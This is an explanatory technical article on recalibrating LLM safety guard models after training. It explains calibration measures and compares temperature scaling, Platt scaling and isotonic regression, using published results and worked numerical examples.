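# Recalibrating LLM content safety classifiers after training

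## What does recalibrating a safety classifier mean?

A guard model is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Developers use guard models to screen users' messages before a chatbot answers and to screen the chatbot's answers before users see them. Each label comes with a probability, which an operator can use to decide whether to block a message or send it to a human reviewer. These probabilities are often wrong. For example, perhaps only 80% of the labels given a probability of 99% are correct. Recalibration corrects the probabilities after training by passing the model's score through a simple function, without changing the model itself.

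### Guard models and the unsafe probability

Many guard models follow the pattern of Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (*Llama Guard*, 2023) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a general language model, on prompts and responses labelled by an in-house team. Llama Guard's input contains a list of harm categories, the conversation, and an instruction on whose messages to judge. Its output begins with a single token, "safe" or "unsafe". After "unsafe", a second line lists the violated categories.

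The instruction specifies whether the model classifies the user's messages (prompt classification) or the chatbot's replies (response classification). The two labels can differ. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo, so the prompt is safe and the response is unsafe. The reverse happens when a chatbot refuses a harmful request.

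Guard models have separate instructions for classifying prompts and responses, but their scores for responses partly reflect the prompts. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, replaced the chatbot's response with a blank space and asked Llama Guard 3 to classify the response. A blank response is harmless whatever the prompt, but the average probability of "safe" was 62.9% after safe prompts and 16.4% after unsafe ones.

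The probability itself comes from the model's first output token. For every token in its vocabulary, a language model computes a raw number called a logit, and a higher logit makes the token more likely. Researchers take the logits of the two label tokens, z(unsafe) and z(safe), and ignore all the others:

P(unsafe) = exp(z(unsafe)) / [exp(z(unsafe)) + exp(z(safe))]

This quantity, the unsafe probability, depends only on the difference between the two logits, s = z(unsafe) − z(safe), which equals ln(P(unsafe)/P(safe)) and is called the log-odds score. A score of 0 means an unsafe probability of 50%, a score of 3 about 95%, and a score of 6 about 99.8%. The formula is the same for guard models that use other label words, such as "harmful" and "unharmful" or "yes" and "no". The Qwen3Guard family of guard models adds a third label, "controversial", which its strict mode counts as unsafe and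 its loose mode counts as safe (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025).

### Calibration and its measures

Calibration is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Confidence here means the probability of whichever label the model chose, so an unsafe probability of 5% amounts to 95% confidence in "safe". Perfect calibration requires that, for every value p between 0 and 1,

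P(label correct | confidence = p) = p

A model is overconfident when its accuracy is lower than its confidence. Guo and colleagues found overconfidence in many neural networks of the 2010s, though not in an older, smaller one. They linked it to how the newer networks learn, but did not claim to have proven the cause. Training rewards a high probability on the correct label. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower its training loss further only by raising its confidence, and that extra confidence is not justified on new examples.

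Researchers use reliability diagrams to see miscalibration. They sort predictions into bins by confidence and plot each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. The points fall on the diagonal if the model is calibrated and below it if the model is overconfident. Researchers usually include a histogram of confidences because the diagram does not show how many predictions fall into each bin.

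Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence over the bins, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total, acc(b) is the share of correct labels in the bin and conf(b) is the bin's average confidence. Suppose a guard model classifies 1,000 prompts, and suppose three bins are enough:

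| Confidence bin | Prompts | Average confidence | Correct labels | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 100 | 60% | 58 | 58% | 2 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 |
| 70–90% | 200 | 80% | 140 | 70% | 10 | 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 |
| 90–100% | 700 | 98% | 581 | 83% | 15 | 0.7 × 15 = 10.5 |

The ECE is 0.2 + 2.0 + 10.5 = 12.7 percentage points. Most of it comes from the top bin, which holds most of the prompts, and real guard models behave similarly. With only two labels, the confidence cannot be below 50%, so if a study divides the range from 0 to 100% into fifteen equal bins, as is common, only the top eight can contain any prompts.

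Two other measures need no bins. Both compare p, the classifier's probability that an item is unsafe, with the item's true label y, which is 1 if harmful and 0 if benign. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)². The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average over all items of −ln(p) for harmful items and −ln(1 − p) for benign ones. Lower is better for both.

The Brier score and NLL differ in how they treat confident mistakes. A harmful prompt with an unsafe probability of 30% adds 0.49 to the Brier sum and 1.20 to the NLL sum. At 1%, it adds 0.98 and 4.61. As the probability approaches zero, the Brier penalty approaches 1 while the NLL penalty grows without limit. For comparison, a guard model that returns 50% for every prompt scores 0.25 on Brier and 0.69 on NLL. Researchers often report both measures beside ECE as a check. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021),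 for instance, used them to confirm that its findings did not depend on the choice of ECE.

### Calibration is separate from ranking

Ranking is how well a classifier's scores place harmful items above benign ones, regardless of the scores' numerical values. A guard model can rank well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse.

Suppose two safety classifiers, Guard A and Guard B, each score the same 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. Guard A gives every harmful prompt an unsafe probability of 99% and every benign prompt 90%. It ranks all the harmful prompts above the benign ones, so a threshold of 95% would separate them without error, but its probabilities for the benign prompts are far too high. At the usual threshold of 50%, it labels every prompt unsafe and is wrong about half of them, and its ECE is 45.5 points. Guard B gives every prompt 50%. Its ECE is zero because half of the prompts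 are harmful, but its scores can't distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones.

Published evaluations of guard models have mostly measured ranking. Inan and colleagues evaluated Llama Guard by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises how well a score separates harmful items from benign ones over all possible thresholds. AUPRC depends only on the order of the scores. Guard A would get a perfect AUPRC, so a high value is no evidence that the probabilities are calibrated.

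Real models can also rank well but be poorly calibrated. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested auxiliary models that estimate whether a guard model's verdict is correct. Across 13 datasets outside their training data, these models were good at ranking correct verdicts above incorrect ones, but even the best calibrated had an ECE of about 21 points.

### What "post-hoc" means

Post-hoc recalibration keeps a trained model's weights fixed and changes only the function that turns its score into a probability. The usual procedure is to run the guard model on labelled examples held out from training, record its log-odds scores, and choose the function whose probabilities best fit the labels. Every new score then passes through that function. For example, halving a log-odds score of 3 lowers the predicted probability that the content is unsafe from 95% to 82%. Some methods need no labelled examples and estimate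 the correction from the model's behaviour on empty or unlabelled inputs.

This takes far less compute than retraining, but it limits what recalibration can achieve. If the function always rises with the score, it keeps the items in the same order, so it could repair Guard A but not Guard B. No function can separate two items that have the same score. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard model that writes out its reasoning before the verdict. For that model, 99.8% of scores were at zero or one, which leaves little for recalibration to adjust.

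The method also needs the logits, which many commercial moderation services do not expose. Guo and colleagues assumed that the examples used for fitting come from the same distribution as those met in use, an assumption that matters for guard models.

### How miscalibrated are guard models?

Developers train a guard model to produce the right label and mostly check whether it separates harmful text from benign text. Operators often need its confidence to be accurate too, since a rule such as "block above 90%" has a stable meaning only if roughly nine in ten verdicts at 90% confidence are correct. Many guard models make most of their predictions with over 90% confidence but are right much less often than that. The gap varies with the kind of text, and an operator may have no labelled examples from their own traffic to measure it. Correcting the confidence after training takes little compute,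 and it solves the problem if it closes the gap and the gap stays closed when the text changes.

Liu and colleagues (ICLR 2025) made the most detailed measurements of the gap. They tested nine open-weight guard models from 2023 and 2024. Six can classify both prompts and responses: Llama Guard 1, 2 and 3, two versions of NVIDIA's Aegis-Guard (Defensive and Permissive), and WildGuard. The other three, MD-Judge and two classifiers from the HarmBench project, were tested only on responses. Of the twelve datasets, seven contain prompts, four contain responses, and one contains jailbreak attacks, which are inputs designed to evade safety measures. Because guard models and datasets categorize harm differently, the researchers scored only the safe/unsafe decision. They computed ECE with 15 equal bins.

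None of the guard models was well calibrated. On prompts, average ECE ranged from 14.4 points for WildGuard to 28.5 for the original Llama Guard. On responses, it ranged from 11.4 for MD-Judge to 28.0 for the Llama-based HarmBench classifier. ECE also varied widely between datasets. Llama Guard's was 9.0 on OpenAI's moderation dataset and 68.1 on HarmBench's prompts.

The best average ECE for prompts, WildGuard's 14.4, is if anything too favorable, because two of the seven datasets, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench's prompts, contain only harmful items. A guard model that answered "unsafe" with full confidence to everything would have an ECE of zero on both, and WildGuard did very well on them. Over the five datasets that mix harmful and benign prompts, WildGuard's average rises to 18.1, and Aegis-Guard Permissive has the lowest, at 15.5.

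Liu and colleagues' reliability diagrams show overconfidence in six of the nine models, all except MD-Judge and the two Aegis-Guards. They also found that, on most datasets, the three Llama Guards missed harmful items far more often than they flagged benign ones. On the WildGuardMix test prompts, the original Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the harmful items and wrongly flagged 2.4% of the benign ones. An operator who trusted its confident "safe" verdicts on such prompts would let many harmful ones through.

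All nine models are now at least two years old. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen guard models on seven public datasets, and the newer ones were not noticeably better. The table shows six of the thirteen. The AUPRC column averages over six datasets, and the ECE and NLL columns also include PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look suspicious.

| Guard model | Release | AUPRC (higher is better) | ECE, points (lower is better) | NLL (lower is better) |
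|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2024 | 87.3 | 9.5 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 2024 | 92.7 | 10.9 | 0.48 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 2024 | 90.6 | 12.6 | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 2025 | 84.1 | 12.7 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 2025 | 94.1 | 13.8 | 0.48 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 2026 | 92.7 | 8.8 | 0.33 |

Qwen3Guard 8B has the best ranking of all thirteen models but a worse ECE than Llama Guard 3, which is about a year older. Its smaller versions have ECEs of 14.2 and 16.6. This may be partly because Lek and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which makes false alarms on harmless prompts more likely. Without PHTest its ECE drops to 12.2, still above the 9.8 of Llama Guard 3 and the 8.8 of WildGuard on the same six datasets. Llama Guard 4 shows why it helps to measure NLL as well. Its ECE is almost the same as NemoGuard's, but its NLL is more than three times as high. That NLL is also much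 worse than the 0.69 of a model that always returns 50%, so some of its mistakes must be extremely confident.

LLaDA-Guard has the lowest ECE, but it is Lek and colleagues' own model, so an independent test would be useful. It compares how well the text fits the label "safe" with how well it fits "unsafe", whereas an ordinary guard model predicts the label from the text. This is a new way to train a guard model and doesn't help to repair an existing one.

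ECE values are not reliably comparable across papers, so comparisons within one study are safer. Liu and colleagues report an ECE of 19.8 for WildGuard on ToxicChat, a dataset of real user prompts, while Lek and colleagues report 8.0. Differences in dataset version, prompt template or number of bins could explain some of the gap, but it is hard to say which matters most.

Other recent work also found large calibration errors, with exceptions. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) retrained guard models to answer more consistently when a text is reworded, and reported that this cut the ECE of the Llama Guard models by 35–40%. On the BeaverTails dataset, Llama Guard 3 still had an ECE of 23 to 29 points afterwards. *UniGuard* (2026) reported that a new 0.6-billion-parameter guard model had an ECE 35 points lower on average than the Qwen3Guard of the same size, which implies that Qwen3Guard's own ECE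 averaged at least 35 points. The test used task formats such as records of AI agents' actions, where Qwen3Guard also classified poorly, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary chat. By contrast, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports an ECE of only 4.3 points, before any correction, for an image and text guard model that outputs just a label.

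## How do temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression work?

All three methods use labelled examples to learn how to convert a guard model's log-odds score s into a corrected probability that the content is unsafe. They differ in how freely they can reshape the score. Temperature scaling divides s by one number. Platt scaling multiplies s by one number and adds another. Isotonic regression sorts scores into steps and gives every score on a step the same probability.

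| Method | Corrected unsafe probability | What the labelled examples determine |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | σ(s/T) | one number, T > 0 |
| Platt scaling | σ(a·s + b) | a slope a and an intercept b |
| Isotonic regression | m(s), a non-decreasing step function | the position and height of every step |

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns a log-odds score back into a probability. The guard model's probability doesn't change when T = 1, or when the slope is 1 and the intercept is 0.

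The methods are much older than guard models. Support vector machines output a score but no probability, so Platt (1999) fitted the S-shaped curve σ to turn their scores into probabilities. Zadrozny and Elkan applied isotonic regression to classifiers in 2001 and 2002. Guo and colleagues introduced temperature scaling in 2017 as a simplified form of Platt scaling for classifiers with many labels, and they knew of no earlier use of it for calibration. But in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) report that the statistician D. R. Cox fitted the same single number in 1958 to test whether a set of probabilities was calibrated.

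### Temperature scaling

Dividing both label logits by T also divides their difference s by T, so the corrected probability is σ(s/T). When T = 3, dividing the log-odds by T takes the cube root of the odds. An unsafe probability of 99% means odds of 99 to 1, which become about 4.6 to 1, or a probability of 82%. An unsafe probability of 30% becomes 43%.

Both probabilities moved toward 50% and neither crossed it. No temperature can move a probability across 50%, because dividing s by a positive T doesn't change its sign. A temperature above 1 moves all probabilities toward 50%, and a temperature below 1 moves them toward 0 or 100%. The guard model's labels at the 50% threshold therefore stay the same, and so does its accuracy.

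Temperature scaling is guaranteed to leave decisions unchanged only at the 50% threshold. If an operator blocks everything with an unsafe probability above 90%, then after scaling with T = 3, the same rule blocks only items whose original probability was above 99.86%.

The fitted T gives the lowest NLL on the labelled examples. Guo and colleagues found it in about ten steps of a standard optimiser, which took a fraction of a second. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the loss is convex in 1/T, so any well-tuned optimiser should find the minimum.

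At the value of T that minimizes the loss, the actual loss on the labelled examples equals the loss that would be expected if the corrected probabilities were true. When a model is overconfident, the actual loss is higher than the expected loss, and raising T closes the gap.

The fit can fail if the guard model makes no mistakes on the labelled examples. Raising every confidence then always lowers the loss, so the best T is zero and every corrected probability becomes 0 or 100%. Mattei and Loureiro think the more realistic cause of failure is a calibration set that is too small, and the correction then makes overconfidence worse. They suggest requiring T to be at least 1, so the corrected model cannot be more confident than the original. Slightly smoothing the labels also helps.

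### Platt scaling

Platt scaling adds an intercept to temperature scaling. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast classifiers, notes that temperature scaling is the special case with a slope of 1/T and an intercept of zero. An intercept of b multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by e^b for every item, which is a factor of about 1.65 when b = 0.5. The table shows four unsafe probabilities after temperature scaling with T = 3, and after Platt scaling with the same slope and an intercept of 0.5.

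| Original unsafe probability | Log-odds score s | T = 3 | Slope 1/3, intercept 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.60 | 82% | 88% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 53% | 65% |
| 30% | −0.85 | 43% | 55% |
| 10% | −2.20 | 32% | 44% |

The item at 30% ends up at 55%, so the guard model now flags it. The corrected probability is 50% where a·s + b = 0, or s = −b/a. Here that is a score of −1.5, which corresponds to an original unsafe probability of 18%. The intercept has therefore lowered the decision threshold on the original probability from 50% to 18%, and the model labels everything above that "unsafe".

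Platt scaling's intercept is useful when a guard model errs mostly in one direction. Flach notes in a tutorial on calibration that a classifier can be overconfident about one label and underconfident about the other, in which case its probabilities all need to go up or all need to go down. Temperature scaling can't do this, because it moves probabilities on either side of 50% in opposite directions. The original Llama Guard is a natural candidate for a positive intercept, because it missed most of the harmful WildGuardMix prompts but flagged few benign ones.

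Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction that never changes a label. With two labels, adding a nonzero constant b changes the sign of some scores close to zero, and so changes their labels. Mattei and Loureiro therefore recommend temperature scaling for very accurate classifiers. Keeping every label is a drawback for a guard model that misses many harmful prompts, because many of those labels are wrong.

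Developers fit the slope and intercept together, again by minimising the NLL. The intercept adds a second condition at the minimum, which is that the average corrected probability must equal the share of harmful items among the labelled examples. Temperature scaling lacks this condition, and Mattei and Loureiro warn that changing the temperature can have unexpected effects on the predicted share of each label. For example, suppose a guard model gives 90 prompts an unsafe probability of 1% and ten prompts 99%. Setting T = 3 raises the average from 10.8% to 24%, although the labels have not changed.

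Platt scaling can also fail on easy data. If every harmful example scores above every benign one, the best slope is infinite and the probabilities again go to 0 and 100%. To prevent this, Platt replaced the labels 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme targets. *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) gives these targets as (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) for harmful examples and 1/(N₋ + 2) for benign ones, where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of each. With 20 harmful and 80 benign prompts, the targets are 95.5% and 1.2%. *A note on Platt's probabilistic outputs for support vector machines* (Lin, Lin and Weng, 2007) gives a fitting algorithm that avoids the numerical problems of Platt's own.

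The effect of Platt scaling also depends on whether its input is the predicted probability or the log-odds score. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that Platt scaling slightly worsened neural networks that were already well calibrated, because it pushed their predictions away from 0 and 1. They evidently used the predicted probability as the input, and in that case no slope and intercept can leave every probability unchanged. With the log-odds score as input, a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 keep every probability the same, so the fit can leave a well-calibrated guard model unchanged.

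An operator who sees only the unsafe probability can compute the log-odds score from it, and Mattei and Loureiro show that nothing is lost by working from probabilities instead of logits. The probability needs enough decimal places, because one rounded to 1.00 could correspond to any score above about 5.3.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of harm. Among all functions that never decrease, it picks the one with the lowest Brier score on the labelled examples.

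The usual algorithm for isotonic regression, pooling adjacent violators, dates from 1955. As Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana describe it, the algorithm sorts the labelled examples by score and treats each one as a block whose value is its label, 1 or 0. Wherever a block's value is equal to or higher than the next block's, the algorithm merges the two and gives the merged block the average of its labels. It repeats this until the values rise from each block to the next. The final blocks are the steps of the function, and their values are the corrected probabilities.

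Suppose a developer has eight labelled prompts. The table shows each prompt's score and label, and the probability each of the three methods gives it after being fitted to these eight prompts. Platt scaling is fitted here with plain 0 and 1 labels.

| Score s | Original | True label | Temperature (T = 3.3) | Platt (slope 0.32, intercept −0.14) | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | 5% | benign | 29% | 25% | 0% |
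| −1.8 | 14% | harmful | 37% | 33% | 33% |
| −0.9 | 29% | benign | 43% | 39% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 57% | benign | 52% | 49% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 69% | harmful | 56% | 53% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 82% | harmful | 61% | 58% | 67% |
| 2.6 | 93% | benign | 69% | 67% | 67% |
| 4.1 | 98% | harmful | 78% | 76% | 100% |

In order of increasing score, the first violation is a harmful prompt at −1.8 followed by a benign one at −0.9. Merging them gives a block with a value of 1/2. The next prompt, at 0.3, is also benign, so it joins the block and the value falls to 1/3. The harmful prompts at 0.8 and 1.5 merge with the benign one at 2.6 into a block with a value of 2/3. The lowest and highest prompts stay in blocks of their own, with values of 0 and 1.

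The original probabilities are overconfident. Their NLL is 0.81, which is worse than the 0.69 of a model that always returns 50%. Temperature and Platt scaling both reduce it to 0.64. Four of the eight prompts are harmful, and the average corrected probability is 53% with temperature scaling and exactly 50% with Platt scaling. Platt scaling's small negative intercept also correctly changes the label of the prompt at 0.3 from unsafe to safe.

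Isotonic regression reaches an NLL of 0.48, the lowest of the three, but this is measured on the same eight prompts used to fit it. Its bottom step assigns a 0% probability of harm to any prompt scoring −3.0 or lower, based on a single benign prompt. If a new harmful prompt scored −3.5, its corrected probability would be 0% and its NLL would be infinite. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling never return exactly 0% or 100% for a finite score, as long as T or the slope is finite.

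Isotonic regression's extra flexibility helps when the miscalibration has an unusual shape. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that Platt scaling works best when the distortion is S-shaped, while isotonic regression can correct any distortion that keeps the order of the scores. Isotonic regression worked better for Naive Bayes classifiers, which tend to push probabilities toward 0 and 1.

### Ranking and ties

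Temperature scaling always preserves the ranking of items, and so does Platt scaling if its slope is positive. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, gives a short proof for any strictly increasing correction g. The items whose corrected probability g(s) is at least t are exactly those whose original score s is at least g⁻¹(t), so thresholds on either one can select the same groups of items. The correction therefore doesn't change the trade-off between missed harm and false alarms, or ranking measures such as AUPRC.

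A negative slope would reverse the ranking. It can occur if harmful items tend to score lower than benign ones in the labelled examples, which suggests a problem with the data or the guard model. In Shen's experiments with 22 combinations of model and task, every fitted slope was positive.

Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two items, but it creates ties. In the example above, eight different scores became four different probabilities. An operator who wants to send the most suspicious 20% of prompts to human reviewers may find that a large group shares the same probability and can't be ranked by it. In Shen's models, isotonic regression reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels per combination from 20.2 to 5.3, and in the worst cases it left only one. Operators can keep the original scores to break ties.

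All three methods assume that the original ranking is worth keeping. They can't represent a case where prompts scoring 2 are harmful more often than prompts scoring 4, which could happen if a certain style of harmless prompt gets very high scores. *Binary classifier calibration using an ensemble of piecewise linear regression models* (2022) calls this assumption the key limitation of isotonic regression and proposes averaging many functions that are allowed to decrease slightly in places.

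### How many labelled examples does each method need?

All three methods must be fitted on examples the guard model wasn't trained on. A model usually does better on its training examples than on new ones, so a correction fitted to them would make the model look more reliable than it is. In the extreme case Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana describe, the model separates its training examples perfectly, and the fitted curve outputs only 0 and 1.

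There is no fixed minimum number of labelled examples for fitting these methods. Guo and colleagues used validation sets ranging from 872 film reviews to 25,000 images, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana mostly used 1,000 cases, and Shen used 200 questions. Temperature scaling estimates only one number, T, so it should need the fewest examples. The number of mistakes also matters, because confident correct verdicts contribute almost nothing to the fit. On 200 prompts, a guard model with 95% accuracy makes ten mistakes, and T depends heavily on how confident the model was in those ten. A single wrongly labelled prompt with an extreme score can raise T considerably.

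Isotonic regression needs more examples because it estimates each step using only the examples on it. If 50 prompts fall on a step and the true share of harmful ones is 80%, the estimate will typically be off by about 6 percentage points. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that isotonic regression overfits more easily than Platt scaling and does worse when data are scarce. With a few hundred labelled prompts, temperature or Platt scaling is the safer choice.

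Isotonic regression is more flexible than temperature scaling, but it does not always calibrate better, even with thousands of examples. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling had a lower ECE on nearly every image task, often by several points. This result did much to make temperature scaling popular, but most of the tasks had between 10 and 1,000 labels, while a guard model usually has two. On the only task with two labels, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 6.6 points to 1.8 and isotonic regression cut it to 1.7. Matrix scaling, which amounts to Platt scaling when there are only two labels, also cut it to 1.8. The intercept in Platt scaling made no visible difference, presumably because the original errors were not skewed toward one label.

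### When no temperature is enough

Shen's experiments show what happens when the errors are lopsided. They tested eleven small open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers grade-school science, and TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions. With each answer, they stated a confidence between 0 and 100. The results carry over to guard models only by analogy, because the tasks are question answering rather than moderation and the confidence is a number that the model writes out. The mathematics is the same, with the stated confidence c, as a fraction, replacing the unsafe probability and ln(c/(1 − c)) replacing s.

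Most of the models were confident whether or not they were right. The median stated confidence was between 80 and 100% for every model on both tasks, while the smallest models answered only about a quarter of the questions correctly. Shen proves that no temperature can calibrate a model whose confidence is always above 50% and whose accuracy is below 50%. Each log-odds score is positive, so it stays positive after division by T, and every corrected confidence stays above 50%. Gaps in different bins can't cancel out in the ECE, so it is at least as large as the overall gap:

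ECE ≥ average confidence − accuracy > 1/2 − accuracy

The results came close to this limit. Shen searched temperatures up to 100, and for 8 of the 22 combinations the search ended at 100, which leaves nearly every confidence just above 50%. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had an accuracy of 22.4% on TruthfulQA, so its ECE could not fall below 27.6 points, and it was 28.3 points with temperature scaling.

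Platt scaling can lower confidence below 50% because it has an intercept. On ARC, the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model had an accuracy of 25.5% and an ECE of 68.7 points. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 26.2 points, Platt scaling to 3.0 and isotonic regression to 2.8.

Despite the low ECE, this model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.516. Platt scaling must have reduced the ECE mostly by lowering nearly all the confidences to about 25%, which makes the model much like Guard B in the earlier example.

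Temperature scaling had a lower ECE than Platt scaling in 6 of the 22 combinations, by at most 2 points. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was well calibrated on ARC from the start, and both methods raised its ECE from 2.3 points to 3.3. These results contradict Shen's statements in the same paper that Platt scaling improved calibration in every case and that temperature scaling always did worse. With only 200 questions for fitting, though, differences this small may be noise. The large gaps between the two methods appear where the models were confident and mostly wrong.

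Temperature scaling can also fail to calibrate a guard model. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 68.1 points on HarmBench's prompts, which are all harmful, so it almost certainly labelled most of them safe with high confidence. If its accuracy there was 30%, no temperature could bring the ECE below 20 points, because temperature scaling cannot lower a binary classifier's confidence in its chosen label below 50%.

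The problem can also affect only part of the score range, even when overall accuracy is well above 50%. Suppose a guard model gives a group of prompts unsafe probabilities between 20 and 30%, but 60% of them are harmful. The right probability for these prompts is 60%. Temperature scaling can raise their probability to just under 50% at most, and only by moving all the other probabilities toward 50% too. Isotonic regression, or Platt scaling with a positive intercept, can raise it to 60%. The guard model would then flag all of these prompts, including the 40% that are benign.

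## How much do they help on familiar data?

Recalibration usually removes most of a classifier's calibration error when the fitting and test examples come from the same source, which is the easiest test for a correction. Liu and colleagues also tried temperatures fitted on other datasets, a harder test that a later section covers.

### Temperature scaling in Safety-Flag

Hu published a detailed test of this kind in *Safety-Flag* in July 2026. Hu took 198 to 200 items, about half of them harmful, from each of seven public safety datasets, for a total of roughly 1,400. The datasets include BeaverTails, the WildGuard prompts and XSTest, which contains harmless prompts that look dangerous.

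The classifiers were six general-purpose chat models from 2023 and 2024, not guard models. Each model read an item and chose option A (flag it) or option B (don't flag it). The probabilities of the two letters give a log-odds score, just as the probabilities of "unsafe" and "safe" do for a guard model.

Hu split the pooled items at random into two halves, found the T with the lowest NLL on one half, and measured ECE on the other. The table shows means and standard deviations (±) over 20 splits. The last column averages the reduction within each split, so it differs slightly from the ratio of the two ECE columns.

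| Model | Accuracy | Fitted T | ECE before (points) | ECE after (points) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 74.5% | 5.7 ± 0.4 | 19.8 | 3.5 ± 1.1 | 6.0× |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 6.2 ± 0.3 | 16.9 | 3.7 ± 1.1 | 5.0× |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.4% | 5.9 ± 0.3 | 12.5 | 3.8 ± 1.0 | 3.5× |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 2.7 ± 0.2 | 12.5 | 4.8 ± 1.2 | 2.8× |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.5% | 8.1 ± 0.4 | 19.4 | 5.1 ± 1.5 | 4.1× |
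| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 9.0 ± 1.2 | 36.8 | 11.8 ± 2.0 | 3.2× |

Every fitted T is well above 1, so all six models were overconfident. A T of 9.0 lowers an unsafe probability of 99.99% to 74%. A model's accuracy doesn't predict the T it needs. Qwen2.5-7B was more accurate than OLMo-2-7B but needed a T three times as large, so an operator has to fit T separately for each model.

Hu also asked each model to state its confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. For all six models, this stated confidence was better calibrated than the uncorrected token probability. Temperature scaling was better still for five of them, often by a wide margin. Mistral-7B, for example, had an ECE of 16.6 points with stated confidence and 3.5 with temperature scaling.

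These results apply only indirectly to guard models, because Hu did not fit temperatures for them. Hu did run four guard models on the same benchmark, leaving out one dataset of moral judgements. Their uncorrected ECEs were 7.6 points for Aegis, 9.2 for WildGuard, 15.5 for Llama Guard 3 and 17.8 for the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, Google's guard model. The general-purpose models averaged 20.5 on the same datasets, so guard models probably have less to gain from recalibration. The comparison slightly favors WildGuard and Aegis, because their training data overlap with the datasets of the same names.

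A fitted T may also suit only the version of the prompt it was fitted on, since swapping the letters of the two options changed some models' errors considerably, as a later section describes.

### Why Llama-3.1-8B stayed miscalibrated

Llama-3.1-8B still had an ECE of 11.8 points after temperature scaling, more than twice that of any other model. It flagged 85% of the benign items and missed only 8% of the harmful ones. The high ECE may remain because the model's errors are one-sided, which temperature scaling cannot correct. Hu's other results support part of this explanation.

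OLMo-2-7B's errors were also very lopsided, but in the opposite direction. It missed 54% of the harmful items and flagged 10% of the benign ones. Temperature scaling still brought its ECE down to 4.8 points, so the method can work despite one-sided errors. Temperature scaling fails when a sizeable group of a model's verdicts are wrong more often than right, because no temperature can lower the confidence in those verdicts below 50%.

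Hu reports each model's error rate on the most confident half of its verdicts, and accuracy on the other half can be calculated by subtraction. Llama-3.1-8B was right on 67% of its more confident verdicts but only about 40% of its less confident ones. The other five models were right on 60% to 77% of their less confident verdicts.

The gap for Llama-3.1-8B's less confident half is therefore nearly 10 points at best, whatever T is. That half contains 50% of the items, so its gap adds at least 4.8 points to the ECE, provided the two halves fall into different bins. The other 7 points or so must come from the single slope fitting the whole range of scores poorly.

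An intercept would probably help. Llama-3.1-8B flagged about 89% of all items, so most of its less confident verdicts are flags. A negative intercept would lower the corrected probability of the weakest flags below 50%, turning them into "safe" verdicts. In Shen's experiments, Platt scaling calibrated small models that were confident and mostly wrong, which temperature scaling could not do. Hu did not try Platt scaling, but released every model's verdict and confidence for each item, so its effect would be easy to check.

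Hu also calculates ECE separately for harmful and benign items. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 3.0 points on the harmful items and 73.0 on the benign ones. These figures show which way the model errs but not how much recalibration could help, because even a perfectly calibrated classifier would score badly on this measure. Of the items it rates 90% likely to be unsafe, one in ten is benign, and each of those counts as a wrong verdict with 90% confidence.

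The same limit applies to a classifier that misses too much. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier for prompt injection (text that tries to take over an AI application by giving it new instructions). They fitted T on 2,000 examples and tested it on 47,611 others, 88% of them attacks. The 86-million-parameter version missed 93% of the attacks before and after scaling. Its overall accuracy was about 17%, so no temperature could have brought its ECE below 33 points.

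Temperature scaling reduced ECE from 82.1 points to 57.1. NLL improved more, from 5.06 to 1.10, but a classifier that always returned 50% would have scored 0.69. Lan and colleagues describe their test data as a shifted mixture, so the remaining error reflects the change in data as well as the limits of temperature scaling.

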